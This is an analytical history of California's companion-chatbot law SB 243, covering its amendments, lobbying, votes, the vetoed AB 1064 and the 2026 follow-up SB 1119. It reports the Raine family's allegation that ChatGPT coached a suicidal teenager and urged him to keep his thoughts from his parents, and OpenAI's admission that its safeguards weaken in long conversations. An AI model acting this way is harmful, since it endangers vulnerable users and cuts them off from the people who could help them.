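On 27 August 2025, while SB 243 was on the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file, Padilla wrote to every member of the Legislature about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita who had died by suicide that April. Adam's parents were suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The letter relies heavily on the family's court filings (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, 2025). According to those filings, Adam first used ChatGPT for homework, then came to confide in it and repeatedly told it that he was going to kill himself. The family alleges that the chatbot coached him and encouraged him to keep his thoughts from them.

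The case gave Padilla an answer to the trade groups that wanted general-purpose models left out of the bill. Adam had used ChatGPT, whereas Sewell Setzer had used a service that sells companionship. Padilla wrote that people "regularly" use general-purpose models as companions. Staff were more cautious in the Assembly's floor analysis, which CalMatters reproduces. They cited a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users in which only a small group used it as a companion, although that group reported more loneliness and less social contact. Padilla cited OpenAI's figure of more than 9 million weekly users in California, so even 1% would be more than 90,000 people.

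Padilla also quoted OpenAI's admission that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become "less reliable in long interactions". In July, Assembly staff had noted that OpenAI and other large developers already had systems for detecting suicidal ideation. OpenAI's statement showed that a company could have such a system and still miss a user in danger, which strengthened the case for the outside audits then in the bill.

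In the letter, Padilla listed "preventing addictive engagement patterns" first among the bill's safeguards. The Appropriations Committee passed the bill two days later with that clause intact, but an amendment removed it six days after that.

### Who asked for the cuts

The Assembly amended the bill on the floor on 4 September. The amendments deleted the reward and engagement clause and the audit requirement, kept the three-hour notices only for known minors, and exempted some video games and voice assistants. They also added the limits on sexual content for known minors. No committee held a hearing on the new text before the Assembly voted on it six days later.

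The public record does not show who asked for the cuts. The official history, which CalMatters reproduces, lists the four earlier rounds of changes as author's amendments, but its entry for 4 September reads only "Read third time and amended". Staff in the two houses did not name anyone in their later analyses. Padilla evidently accepted the changes, since he spoke for the amended bill on the Senate floor a week later.

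Some of the changes addressed complaints from TechNet and its allies about the frequent notices and the cost of audits. These trade groups had also asked the Legislature to exclude general-purpose models and leave enforcement to the Attorney General, but they got neither. All of the trade groups still opposed the bill on 10 September, so if Padilla made a bargain with them, it did not end their opposition. He may have wanted to make the bill easier to defend in court, or to avoid a veto. These motives could all have played a part, and the record does not show which mattered most.

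### Who still supported the bill

The Assembly's floor analysis quotes the letter in which the Tech Oversight Project withdrew its support. The letter gives four reasons:

- **Weaker protections.** The amendments cut back notices, set a low bar for keeping sexual content from minors, and protected only users whom operators knew to be minors. The group argued that operators could easily ignore a user's age.
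- **Exemptions.** They left out video games, where the group believed chatbots were already causing problems for children, and smart speakers such as Amazon's Alexa devices.
- **No audits.** Nobody independent would check whether operators complied.
- **Late reporting.** Operators would not have to report until July 2027.

The group called the amended bill "little more than value signaling" and feared that other states would copy it. It also warned that parents might believe the law protected their children more than it did.

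The complaints about audits and reporting are accurate. The complaint about sexual content is weaker, because the July text had no rule on it, so even a weak one was an addition. The exemptions were also narrower than the group implied in its letter, because each came with conditions. Surprisingly, the group did not list the loss of the reward and engagement clause among its four reasons, though it did write that other amendments concerned it and may have had this one in mind.

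Common Sense Media and the American Academy of Pediatrics, California, had both backed earlier versions of the bill, but their positions by September are harder to establish. In their analysis for the Senate's final vote, California Senate Judiciary Committee staff listed only three supporters as of 10 September: the California Initiative on Technology and Democracy, the California State Association of Psychiatrists and the National AI Youth Council. Eight organizations had registered support in July. CalMatters' list of positions, which gives no dates, still shows both Common Sense Media and the pediatricians as supporters.

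The two groups' absence from the Senate list does not prove that they withdrew their support. The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, is also missing from the list, but its founders publicly thanked Padilla when the bill passed. Common Sense Media may have stopped campaigning for SB 243 without opposing it, since it was backing a stricter bill, AB 1064. There is no similar evidence about the pediatricians' position.

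The list of opponents is clearer and names TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Civil Justice Association of California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The amendments had therefore lost the bill at least one supporter without winning over any of these five opponents.

### Padilla's defense of the narrower bill

Padilla did not publicly answer the Tech Oversight Project point by point. His office described the safeguards as "critical, reasonable, and attainable" in its release on the bill's passage. On the Senate floor, Padilla argued that the industry has an incentive to keep young people hooked, even if their offline relationships suffer.

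That argument fits the July text better than the bill the senators were voting on. Without the reward and engagement clause, an operator could design a chatbot to encourage longer and more frequent use, even by children. The main remaining measure against heavy use required the operator to remind users it knew were minors to take a break every three hours.

The release also dropped the promise to prevent addictive engagement that Padilla had made in his letter two weeks earlier. The first safeguard it listed was now preventing chatbots from exposing minors to sexual content. The release did not mention the audits or explain why the bill had changed. It promised annual reporting on "the connection between chatbot use and suicidal ideation", although the only figure operators would have to report was the number of crisis referrals.

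Padilla made a better case for the compromise after Newsom signed the bill, predicting in the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* that the law would become "the bedrock for further regulation". Jodi Halpern, the Berkeley bioethicist who had backed the bill since January, and the Transparency Coalition both called it a first step. On this view, a limited law was worth having because legislators could extend it later. The Tech Oversight Project disagreed because it feared that other states would copy the law's weaknesses.

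### The final votes

The Assembly passed the bill 59–1 on 10 September, with 41 votes needed. Carl DeMaio, who had voted against it in the privacy committee, cast the only no vote. Of the other two members who had opposed it in committee, Sanchez voted aye and Tangipa has no recorded vote. Another 19 members also have no recorded vote. They include Zbur, who had supported the bill in the Judiciary Committee, so the lack of a recorded vote does not necessarily indicate opposition.

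The Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments on 11 September by 33–3, with four senators not voting, according to LegiScan. The June vote was 28–5. These totals do not establish whether the narrower text won over any of the bill's opponents.

Seven senators did not vote in June: Dahle, Grayson, Hurtado, Ochoa Bogh, Reyes, Seyarto and Valladares. Better attendance alone could account for the larger majority in September. If all 28 June supporters voted aye again, the five extra ayes could have come from these seven, and two June opponents could have missed the vote, giving 33–3 with four not voting. The totals are also consistent with some opponents having changed their minds.

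On the day of the Senate vote, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced that it was investigating seven technology companies over their chatbots' possible harm to children and teenagers. The Legislature sent SB 243 to Newsom on 22 September.

### AB 1064, the stricter bill

Newsom also had to decide on AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from Orinda. Bloomberg Law's *Children Safety Restrictions on AI Chatbots Passed in California* (2025) reported that the Legislature gave the bill final approval on the same day as SB 243.

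Bauer-Kahan had narrowed her bill too. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), the original version would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, along with social scoring systems and some uses of facial recognition. It would also have required developers to classify their systems by potential harm to children and to get parents' written consent before training a model on a child's personal information.

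The final version of AB 1064 concentrated on companion chatbots. It would have barred companies from offering one to a child unless the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of certain harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm. SB 243 instead lets children use companion chatbots and requires operators to follow certain procedures.

That standard would have been difficult for a general-purpose model to meet, because developers can make harmful answers rare, but it is much harder to show that a model could not foreseeably give one. Newsom vetoed the bill, writing in his veto message that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether.

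The bill's supporters were less troubled by the prospect of children losing access to many of these products. After the Legislature passed AB 1064, James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, urged Newsom to sign it and said that AI companions "are not safe for kids under 18". If Steyer is right, that loss of access would be a benefit of the bill. Newsom's objection is stronger for general-purpose models, because a company that couldn't meet the bill's standard might also cut children off from help with schoolwork.

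### The signature and the start dates

Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October, and it became Chapter 677 of the state's 2025 laws. He announced it as part of a package in *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (California Governor's Office, 2025). The release lists 16 bills, nine of which he had already signed.

Newsom said that chatbots and social media can "inspire, educate, and connect" but can also exploit, mislead and endanger children if they lack "real guardrails". He referred to "truly horrific and tragic examples" of harm to young people, and argued that California could regulate the technology and still lead in developing it. He gave these reasons for the whole package of bills. The release links to separate signing messages for two other bills but not for SB 243, and it does not discuss the September amendments.

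Two other bills in the package could affect how SB 243 works. AB 1043 provides for age signals from app stores and operating systems. AB 316 prevents people who develop, alter or use AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, so an operator that a family sues under SB 243 could not use that defense.

Megan Garcia welcomed the signature and said that a companion chatbot would no longer "be able to speak to a child or vulnerable individual about suicide". Her statement goes further than the law, which requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content but does not guarantee that the protocol will always work.

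Most of the law took effect on 1 January 2026, including the crisis protocol, the notices and the right to sue. Only the annual reports start later, on 1 July 2027. A user injured by a violation in February 2026 could therefore sue without waiting for the first reports. The Senate's final analysis lists a delay to "the operative date" among the Assembly's changes, which could wrongly suggest that the whole law started late.

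### What returned in 2026

Padilla and his allies returned to the subject with three bills in 2026, but only SB 1119 became law. SB 300 would have tightened the rule on sexual content but would not have restored any of the deleted provisions. It passed the Senate 38–0 in January, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026). It stalled when the Assembly moved it to the inactive file on 30 August, as CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026) records. On the same day, Padilla had the Senate set aside AB 2023. The Assembly had passed that bill 66–8, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). Setting it aside was not a defeat for its supporters, because SB 1119 was about to pass and the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks had presented the two bills in April as a pair with the same aims.

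SB 1119 is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. The Senate gave it final approval 39–0 on 31 August 2026, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. The table compares the provisions SB 243 lost in September 2025 with the final text of the new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

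| Removed from SB 243 | Under SB 1119 |
|---|---|
| Limits on encouraging more use | Restored for children |
| Limits on unpredictable rewards | Not restored |
| Independent audits | Restored for child safety, with first audits due by 2029 |
| Three-hour notices for all users | Not restored; children get periodic notices |
| Counts of suicidal ideation and of chatbots raising suicide | Not restored |

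For children, some of the new rules are stricter than the clause removed from SB 243. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. By default, a child can use a chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. The audits are also better defined than the ones in SB 243. They must take place every two years, auditors have a right to the documents they need, and operators must publish a summary. But companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

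SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's three duties to known minors and replaces them with broader protections. The new protections start on 1 July 2027, but the repeal has no delayed date, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January. Read literally, SB 1119 leaves six months in which neither the old requirements for break reminders and limits on sexual content nor the new protections apply.
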